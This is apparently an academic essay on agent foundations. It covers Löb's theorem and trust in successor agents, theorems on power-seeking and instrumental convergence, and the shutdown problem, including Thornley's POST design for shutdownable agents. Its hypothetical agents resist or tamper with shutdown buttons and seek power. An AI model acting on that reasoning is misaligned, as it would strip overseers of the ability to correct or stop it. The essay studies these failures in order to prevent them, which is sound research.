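The program's argument for approving its successor doesn't use contraction. It only chains "if the successor opens the valve, T proves that this is safe" with "if T proves that this is safe, it is safe". A system without contraction could therefore approve the successor if it could prove the trust principle. But such a system might be too weak to prove much about pressures and flow rates, and then neither program would ever open the valve.

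Priest considers it more promising to give up modus ponens, which already fails in the Logic of Paradox if "if A then B" means "not A or B". Some inconsistent theories of arithmetic with a logic like this prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and every instance of the trust principle. They don't prove every sentence, so Löb's theorem must fail for them.

Weber objects that the argument that these theories prove all arithmetical truths uses modus ponens, so the argument is invalid if modus ponens is. A system without modus ponens also can't support the line-by-line deductions that mathematicians normally call proofs.

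For the program at the valve, there is a more immediate problem. Suppose the three statements in its argument have these values:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| The successor opens the valve | True |
| T proves that opening the valve is safe | Both true and false |
| Opening the valve is safe | False |
| If the successor opens the valve, T proves that this is safe | Both |
| If T proves that this is safe, it is safe | Both |
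| If the successor opens the valve, it is safe | False |

In this logic, a premise that is both true and false still holds, so the two premises hold even though the conclusion fails. The program can now prove the trust principle, but it can't use it to approve the successor. To do that, it would first have to establish that claims about what T proves are never both true and false, which is close to what it originally couldn't prove.

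A forum post from April 2015, *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, proposed building agents on the Logic of Paradox. "Tiling" agents approve successors that share their design. In the discussion, the author argued that Löb's theorem must fail for the system, because the system proves the trust principle without proving everything. The author wasn't sure which step of the theorem's proof failed, but suggested either a form of modus ponens or the existence of the self-referential sentence, and also warned that any "if" that obeys contraction would be vulnerable to Curry's paradox.

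A commenter asked when a proof that an action achieves the goal would mean that it does. The worry came from the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless series has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. Each agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, and that whatever is provable is true. So each agent leaves the button to its successor, and nobody ever presses it. Self-trust can therefore be a mistake even when a system allows it.

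The agent might also prove both that an action achieves the goal and that it doesn't. If its rule is to act whenever it proves that an action achieves the goal, it will act anyway. A commenter suggested also requiring a proof of "it is not the case that the action leads to failure", but doubted that this would work, because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The doubt is justified, at least when "if A, then B" means "not A or B". Suppose the agent acts and "the goal is achieved" is both true and false. Then "the action leads to failure" is also both true and false, and so is its negation, so the action passes the extra test.

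### Escapes that keep modus ponens

The simplest way for an agent to approve a successor is to use a stronger system than the successor does. Adding the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to T gives a system that can approve a successor that uses T. But the new system still can't prove that its own theorems are true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result that an agent can trust only reasoners with strictly weaker systems. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can therefore have at most ten generations of successors, each with one layer fewer.

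Another option, which Weaver considers, is to let a machine act on a proof of □A wherever it could act on a proof of A. The machine could then rely on its assistant's report without checking the proof. But this rule doesn't cover every case. Suppose the valve may open only if the pressure will stay below a limit in every future minute. The machine might prove that, for each minute n, T proves the pressure will be below the limit in minute n. It still couldn't conclude that the pressure will be below the limit in every minute.

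Weaver shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can always take this last step. Let A(n) be "text n is not a proof of 0 = 1", where n is a text's place in a numbering of all possible texts. This argument can be carried out in T: if text n isn't such a proof, T proves A(n) by a direct check of the text, and if it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves that every A(n) is provable. If T could then prove that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency. Unlike Löb's proof, this argument uses explosion, so it may not carry over to a paraconsistent system.

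Weaver's own solution adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a claim has a perfect rational justification. If A holds, then A is assertible, but the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also doesn't assume the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible.

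A machine that is allowed to act on assertible claims could therefore approve a successor that uses the same system. It would conclude that "opening the valve is safe" is assertible whenever the successor proves it, without concluding that opening the valve is safe. Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, no false arithmetical claim is provably assertible. The designers still have to judge whether the axioms are true and whether assertibility is enough reason to open a valve.

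Löb's theorem also affects logics that describe what agents know or believe. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the most popular ones satisfy Necessitation, Distribution and Introspection, which means that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If such an agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. In the standard logic of knowledge, the agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows every claim, including false ones. In the standard logic of belief, the agent believes that it doesn't believe any contradictions, so by the same theorem it does believe one.

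Ahrenbach constructs two logics that avoid this. One can reasonably deny Introspection for people, who may know something without knowing that they know it. But a program that acts on proofs in ordinary arithmetic can't reject Introspection, because it is a theorem there.

Reasoners that use probabilities may avoid the obstacle, an observation that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit to Stuart Armstrong in *Understanding Trust*. They also prove some first results about when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in.

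If an agent chooses its whole policy at once, it gains nothing by modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how its code works. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single decision settles everything and leaves no later self to trust. If the agent makes each choice separately, Demski and colleagues have to assume that each choice in a good overall policy also looks good on its own, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". These results assume expected utility maximisation, so they don't show that an agent with incoherent preferences would trust its successors.

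*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a hypothetical reasoner that bases its estimates on arguments that fall short of proof. If it learned that there was a good argument for a higher estimate, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody can say much more without a clearer idea of how such a reasoner would work.

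### Programs that cooperate by proof

Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to them. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a claim that depends on k. If T proves, in one argument that covers every k, that

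□ₖp(k) → p(k),

then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof follows Löb's but also counts characters. For example, a proof of "if A then B" with a characters and a proof of A with b characters yield a proof of B with about a + b characters. The result holds if proofs about proofs don't become too long, and Critch expects this to be true of well-designed theorem provers.

A length limit helps with any single claim. T can prove "if A has a proof of at most 100 characters, then A" by checking every text up to that length. If one of them is a proof of A, then A follows. Otherwise, the statement holds because its "if" part is false. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, so this method is useless in practice.

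Critch uses the theorem to show how two programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. Each program can read the other's source code before choosing. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough:

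1. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when the limit is k characters".
2. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
3. T can prove this for every k from FairBot's code.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T proves p(k) for every large enough k.

The same theorem that stops the program at the valve from approving its successor therefore makes cooperation possible here. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that it will, so its own action makes the claim true, whereas a proof that opening the valve is safe doesn't make it safe.

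An earlier program of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so even an added comment in the opponent's code would make it defect. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if both search far enough. Critch also argues that a FairBot can't defect at the last moment, after the other has found its proof, because a program that was going to defect would have different code, and its opponent wouldn't have found the proof.

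### Inconsistent systems and spurious proofs

FairBot does need a consistent proof system to protect itself. If its system uses classical logic and contains a contradiction, FairBot can prove in a few more lines that any opponent will cooperate. It then cooperates even with a program that always defects, and gets the lowest payoff.

This happens only if a contradiction has a proof short enough for FairBot to find. T can easily prove that a program that always defects will defect, so any proof that it will cooperate could be extended to a contradiction with a few more lines. If the shortest proof of a contradiction is much longer than FairBot's limit, FairBot won't find a proof that this opponent cooperates, and it will defect as intended. So for an agent with limited computation, the effect of an inconsistency depends on how hard the contradictions are to find. A paraconsistent system would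 keep a contradiction from implying unrelated statements, but FairBot might still prove both that its opponent will cooperate and that it won't.

Proof-based agents can also go wrong even when their system is consistent and everything it proves is true. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. To be careful, it first searches for a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

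1. Suppose the claim has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then doesn't take the $10, so the claim is true. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is always true.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves that if the claim is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the claim. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Researchers call this a spurious proof. The claim it proves is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it is no reason to prefer the $5. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the same thing happens to an agent with a limited search if the limit is high enough. Switching to a paraconsistent logic doesn't fix this by itself. The Logic of Paradox, for example, also counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. The agent needs a different way to work out what would happen if it took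 an option that it won't take.

In a related problem called the troll bridge, the agent's doubts about its own consistency cause the mistake. A troll will destroy a bridge if an agent with an inconsistent proof system tries to cross it. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing will go well. Suppose its system proves that crossing will go badly. If the agent crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing will go well, so its system is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. The system can therefore prove that if it proves crossing will go badly, then crossing will go badly. By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing will go badly, and the agent doesn't cross, even though the troll would have let it cross if its system is consistent.

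*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) includes such problems in a survey of weaknesses that even a superintelligent system might have. These weaknesses may persist because they rarely affect performance in ordinary situations.

### Does this apply to language models?

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model's judgements, because they aren't the theorems of a fixed system. Suppose we read □A as "the model would agree with A". Necessitation would then require a model that agrees with A to also agree that it would agree with A. Distribution would require it to agree with B whenever it agrees with A and with "if A then B". Models don't reliably meet these requirements, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. A model can therefore conclude that its successor's reasoning is usually right without having to agree with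 every other claim.

This only means the theorem doesn't prevent the model from trusting its successor. Whether that trust is justified depends on other evidence, such as how well the successor did in tests.

The obstacle returns if a model has to rely on a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs. Suppose developers let a model approve its successor only if the checker accepts a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. Suppose also that the successor may take any action that the same checker accepts as provably safe. The model then needs a proof that any action the checker accepts as provably safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, the checker's formal system can prove this for every action only if it also proves that every action is safe. This is true however consistent the model is, because the theorem applies to the checker's formal system.

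Developers could avoid this by giving the checker stronger axioms for approving successors than for approving actions. They could also require the agent to prove less. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that an agent only needs to prove that its successor will follow the rule, meaning that it won't act without a proof of safety and won't build a successor that lacks the same restriction. This doesn't require the trust principle, but the commenter noted that the successors could then never improve their logic.

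The developers could also leave the checker in place and have it verify a proof before each of the successor's actions. Nobody would then have to prove in advance that all the successor's proofs will be right. The developers would still have to make sure that the successor can't bypass the checker and that the checker's definition of "safe" matches what people mean by it.

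## Power-seeking without perfect rationality

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successors, whatever the agent wants. The argument that AI would seek power is about what agents choose, so it seems more likely to depend on their preferences being consistent. The argument usually assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but one version does not.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. It holds that some means help with a wide range of ends, so agents with very different ends are likely to pursue the same means. Bostrom's examples are staying alive, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources, and later writers added power. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that the thesis infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. A billion dollars would help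 most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

### Optimal agents keep their options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of Bostrom's thesis. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

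POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy for R collects, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

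In one example, the agent can go left or right, and each side has two states where it might end up. On the right it can stay in either state, but on the left it can stay in only one and has to keep coming back from the other. Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not the other way round. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

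A related result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent does best to avoid any state it can't leave if it could settle in several others instead. Being switched off is usually modelled as a state the agent can't leave.

The argument relies on optimality in two places. The definition of power assumes that the agent will make the best possible choices later, and the theorem counts the reward functions for which an action is optimal, not those for which an agent would actually take it. An agent with an optimal policy maximises the expected value of one fixed sum of rewards, so it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover agents that have cyclic preferences or make mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex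 environments, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

### Counting without optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require agents to be optimal. Its example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him straight away. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple, so he survives in two of the three outcomes.

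A parameter is anything we can set to change what the agent chooses. For an agent that maximises utility, it is the list of utilities for the three outcomes. The orbit of a setting contains every setting we can get by reshuffling it. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 have an orbit of six:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
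| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the first two rows into the next two, and swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns the first two rows into the last two. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to a fruit, and no two of the settings that lead to death share a counterpart.

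A decision procedure is retargetable from death to the fruits if a swap like this turns every setting that favours death into one that favours a fruit. The counting theorem is that if n different swaps do this, and never produce the same setting twice, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour a fruit as favour death. Here n is 2, but it would be 500 if the game had 500 fruits.

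Many procedures other than maximising are retargetable. The table gives the probability that each one ends with a fruit, depending on the utility of death. Each column covers two of the six settings.

| Procedure | Death = 10 | Death = 5 | Death = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy chooser: picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^utility | 0.007 | 0.993 | Over 0.999 |
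| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Minimiser: takes the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random chooser: ignores the utilities | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stubborn chooser: always dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximiser, the noisy chooser and the minimiser each favour a fruit in four settings and death in two. The satisficer favours a fruit in two settings and is tied in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options, such as always taking the second-best outcome. An agent that follows this rule and ranks the cherry above the apple and the apple above death takes the apple when all three are available, but death when the cherry is gone. No single utility function explains both choices, yet in the full game this agent also favours a fruit in four of the six settings.

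The stubborn chooser isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities has no effect on its choices. But its behaviour is perfectly consistent, and we could describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns 1 to death and 0 to everything else. Consistency and retargetability are therefore separate properties.

### An agent with two conflicting utility functions

Suppose an agent has two utility functions that rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Before each choice, it picks one at random, the first with 60% probability and the second with 40%, and takes the outcome that function ranks highest. A trader can exploit this agent in the same way they can exploit a language model that draws a new ranking for each offer.

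The parameter is now the pair of functions, and a swap exchanges the utilities of two outcomes in both functions at once. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in the first function and the reverse in the second, the orbit again has six settings:

| Utility of death in the two functions | Number of settings | Chance of death | Chance of a fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
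| 0 and 10 | 2 | 40% | 60% |

A fruit is more likely than death in four settings and less likely in two, just as for the maximiser. If the agent drew each function half the time, a fruit would be more likely than death in two settings and equally likely in the other four.

This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Take any setting θ, and let θ′ be the same setting with death and the cherry swapped. Whichever function the agent draws, its choice follows the utilities to their new places, so

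p(cherry | θ′) = p(death | θ)

If θ favours death, the probability on the right is above one half, so θ′ leads to the cherry more than half the time. Swapping death with the apple instead gives a setting that leads to the apple more than half the time. No setting can do both, so the two swaps never produce the same setting, and the theorem applies with n = 2.

The proof only requires the agent to treat the outcomes' labels symmetrically, meaning that if we swap two outcomes in the parameter, we also swap how often the agent chooses them. An agent with preferential gaps can satisfy this condition by picking at random among the options that no other option beats. An agent that prefers death to the cherry, the cherry to the apple and the apple to death can also satisfy it. The three outcomes have equivalent positions in this cycle, so a symmetric rule has to choose each of them a third of the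 time, and the agent survives two times out of three.

Turner and Tadepalli prove their results for single utility functions and for probability distributions over them. The distribution represents an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants, but the mathematics is the same if the agent itself draws its utility function from the distribution. The results would therefore apply to a language model that switches between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest some do, provided the model treats the labels symmetrically.

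### When the labels matter

Language models often fail this condition, because their choices depend on the order or wording of the options. Suppose the game always lists death first. With probability b the agent takes whatever comes first, and otherwise it follows its utilities. The number of settings out of six that favour a fruit now depends on b:

| Value of b | Agent with one utility function | Agent with two, drawn 60% and 40% of the time |
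|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 4 | 4 |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A weak position bias doesn't change the count, but a strong one turns the agent into something like the stubborn chooser. The agent with two utility functions needs less bias to push it towards death, because its preferences partly cancel out. The inconsistency makes the tendency to survive easier for a bias to override, but doesn't remove it by itself.

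If the order of the options is random, the bias favours each outcome equally often and the symmetry returns. A bias in wording may be harder to average out, because people tend to describe the same kind of action in the same words. A model that avoids anything described as "taking control" would do so however we reshuffled its utilities for the outcomes, which can make it safer than the counting theorem suggests. But a bias can also make a model more dangerous than the theorem suggests, since one that readily agrees to anything described as "improving reliability" might gain power whatever its utilities.

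Training can also fail to be retargetable because the algorithm explores too little. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to find a way out of the first room to reach most of the treasure. Turner and Tadepalli say that DQN, an early deep learning method, explores too poorly to learn this, whatever rewards researchers attach to the items. Better algorithms explore more and respond to more of what the designers reward, so Turner and Tadepalli expect retargetability to increase with capability. This seems plausible, since people want AI systems that they can direct to many different tasks.

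### Is the count a forecast?

The theorem counts settings, but developers don't choose settings at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reshuffling the values favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. What people or AI systems are likely to do depends on how they come to have their values.

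Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a sensible agent might value all these states about equally, in which case the prediction fails and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Similarly, if Pac-Man had five different "game over" screens and we counted each as an outcome, five-sevenths of the ways to assign different utilities to the game's seven outcomes would make one of those screens the best.

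Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good ones. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner nevertheless predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He has since decided that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. The later theorem assumes only that changing the reward changes what a trained system does, not that the system pursues its reward. But it still requires that developers might realistically use the reshuffled rewards.

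Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad disputes and treats an AI's desires as random. Even then, when an ideally rational agent faces a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. A bias towards keeping options open appears when there are later choices. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. If its desires are random and it knows which prizes are coming, it has a nine in ten chance of waiting on the first day, because the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best.

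But this bias is weaker than a drive to survive or to gain power. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows more possible futures, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. An action can also be unlikely even when it is more likely than its alternatives. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

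These objections apply to consistent and inconsistent agents alike. The theorem still shows that an agent doesn't need an unusual goal to avoid dead ends, so designers can't assume that most goals are harmless in this respect. To forecast how trained agents will behave, we also need to know which goals training tends to produce. To forecast catastrophe, we need to know how far those agents would go to gain power. Thorstad points out that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

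### Options that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's thesis. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an expected utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the second in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept a loss or a risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives could still do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

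Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Option | Expected utility if all outcomes but one are worth 1, and that one is worth 0 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 |
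|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise the chance of one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants the power to prevent that outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

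The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would be tempted by this unless getting it required large sacrifices or its prospects were already very good. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an AI with a real chance of such power, and much less informative about one that must compete with many others. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would all give way to anyone who asked for something different, so each of them has complete power over the order.

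### One step and a long plan

An agent can make a move that keeps its options open without being able to do much with them. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random destination and driving there from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, one of five possible first moves. If the agent is retargetable over final outcomes, it tends to climb down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. If it is retargetable only over first moves, the counting theorem implies that it tends to choose one of the other four and die.

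The agent with two utility functions can be of either type. If it draws one function at the start and keeps it, it can carry out a long plan as well as a maximiser can. If it draws again at every step, its ability to do so depends largely on whether the two functions agree. Suppose a plan takes ten steps and only the first function favours it. The agent then has a 0.6¹⁰ chance, or about 0.6%, of completing it without interruption. But if the plan is to save money and both functions favour having more of it, the agent will save at every step. Instrumental convergence makes this kind of agreement more likely. An inconsistent agent might therefore gather resources quite steadily and then waste them on conflicting projects.

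An agent that foresees its own changes of mind has less reason to keep its options open. Suppose it can take a prize today that both of its utility functions value at 7, or wait until tomorrow and choose between a cherry and an apple. The first function values the cherry at 10 and the apple at 0, and the second does the reverse. An agent that always used the first function would wait and get 10. But if the agent will draw its function again tomorrow, with a 0.6 chance of the first and a 0.4 chance of the second, waiting is worth only 6 by the first function and 4 by the second. It therefore takes the prize today, whichever function it has drawn. Tarsney's results don't cover this agent, because they assume that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising expected utility.

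The same agent would have a reason to stop changing its mind. If it could commit today to tomorrow's choice, waiting would be worth 10 by whichever function it had drawn. Gallow finds a similar bias in agents with random desires. In a simple case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose the better of two outcomes, while one that changes them will end up with a particular third outcome. If all three are equally likely to be the best, then in two cases out of three the agent does better by keeping its desires.

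## Shutdown and deference

Instrumental convergence gives most agents a reason to avoid shutdown, but whether they would act on it depends on how they choose. Orderly preferences lead an agent to interfere with its off-switch in one well-known theorem, but to accept a person's decision about whether to switch it off in the off-switch game.

### A button and three options

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that knows it has a shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is, say, a 50% chance that someone will press it. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to 90% by trying to cause it. The agent shuts down at once if someone presses the button and carries on otherwise. P is the lottery over futures that the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U is the one it expects if nobody does.

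Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and judges the action accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button |
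| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other |
| Transitivity | The same axiom as in expected utility theory |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers U to P exactly when it prefers a higher chance of U, with P otherwise, to a lower one |

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers U to P, and reliably try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers P to U. The chance of U is 90% if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 10% if it tries to cause the pressing. The other assumptions ensure that the three actions differ only in these chances, so Better Chances implies that the agent will choose the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

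Completeness isn't on the list, but it affects how often the agent will have a preference between U and P. Suppose an agent looks for facts, and can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference only by being indifferent, and each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life. So it is indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference, and so a reason to tamper with the button.

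An agent may also accept losses to avoid shutdown. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and considers a period without discoveries no better or worse than being shut down. Thornley shows that it would then give up 50 facts in the first period to avoid shutdown in the second. A more patient agent would give up even more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

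### Cycles, gaps and changing menus

An agent that breaks one of these assumptions escapes the theorem, but may still tamper with the button.

Suppose the fruit agent, which has cyclic preferences, prefers any fruit to being off. If it expects a pear when it stays on, it only has to compare a pear with shutdown, so the cycle doesn't affect its choice. The proof uses transitivity only to link outcomes that differ in whether the agent tampered with the button. The proof doesn't need this link for an agent that treats these as the same outcome, so such an agent will prevent shutdown despite its cycle. Thornley also finds it hard to see how breaking transitivity could help.

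A preference cycle that includes shutdown can make an agent unsafe. Suppose an agent prefers writing reports to being off, being off to answering emails, and answering emails to writing reports. It will prevent shutdown when its next job is a report and cause shutdown when its next job is an email.

If the agent has a preferential gap between U and P, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference among the three actions. If it picks one at random, it tampers with the button two times out of three. A gap between running and shutdown is therefore not enough to make the agent leave the button alone.

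Menu-dependent preferences violate Option Set Independence. Stuart Armstrong proposed violating it deliberately, by giving an agent a utility function with a correcting term that always keeps it indifferent to the button. Thornley thinks the idea has some promise, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents could still fail to be shutdownable. Menu effects that nobody designed are even less reliable, because a model might leave the button alone when it has two options but prevent shutdown when it has three.

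Random changes in preferences don't by themselves make an agent accept shutdown either. An agent that randomly draws one of two utility functions before each choice will prevent shutdown every time if both functions assign higher utility to staying on.

### Gaps put in on purpose

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have gaps in one particular place. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

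- It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. An agent that likes paperclips would always choose a long life with ten paperclips over an equally long one with five. But it would choose at random between a short life with none and a long life with a million. This gap differs from the one between the egg and the album, where adding enough money to one option would create a preference.

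Such an agent would not necessarily allow shutdown only some of the time. A capable agent in the real world rarely gets to choose between certain early shutdown and certain late shutdown. Whatever it does, there is some chance of each. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, POST leads an agent facing such choices to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

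Suppose an agent likes writing reports, and resisting shutdown would take the time it needs to write one:

| Action | If shutdown comes tonight | If shutdown comes next week | Expected number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 2 reports (80% chance) | 6 reports (20% chance) | 2.8 |
| Resist shutdown | 1 report (20% chance) | 5 reports (80% chance) | 4.2 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of reports would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions within each column, and it allows shutdown because that does better in both columns. It can still make long-term investments, because it takes into account what it would achieve in a long life. But it places no value on making a long life more likely.

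The example depends on the agent losing one report by resisting. If it lost nothing, the columns would be tied and the agent might resist at random. Thornley expects resistance nearly always to take at least a little time or energy.

Accidental inconsistency can't replace this design. A model that can't rank two tasks may still prefer doing either one to being shut down. Thornley's agent needs orderly preferences among trajectories of the same length, both to be useful and to care about what it would give up by resisting shutdown. It also has to stick to its plans to avoid the money pump against incomplete preferences. Its random choice between trajectory lengths has to be trained too. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and prevents it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices so that it can't just alternate.

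The design gives up the independence axiom as well as completeness. Suppose gamble A gives a 10% chance of a short life with five reports and a 90% chance of a long life with none. Gamble B gives a 90% chance of a short life with four reports and a 10% chance of a long life with none. If the agent's utility is the number of reports, it prefers A, because A gives more reports in a short life and both gambles give none in a long one. Now replace each gamble with a coin toss between that gamble and a short life with no reports. The average for a short life is then about 0.45 reports with A and 1.89 with B, so the agent prefers B. Mixing both gambles with the same alternative has reversed its preference, which independence forbids. An agent that planned ahead could pay to avoid a later offer of A, like the woman with the lottery ticket, unless it stuck to its plan.

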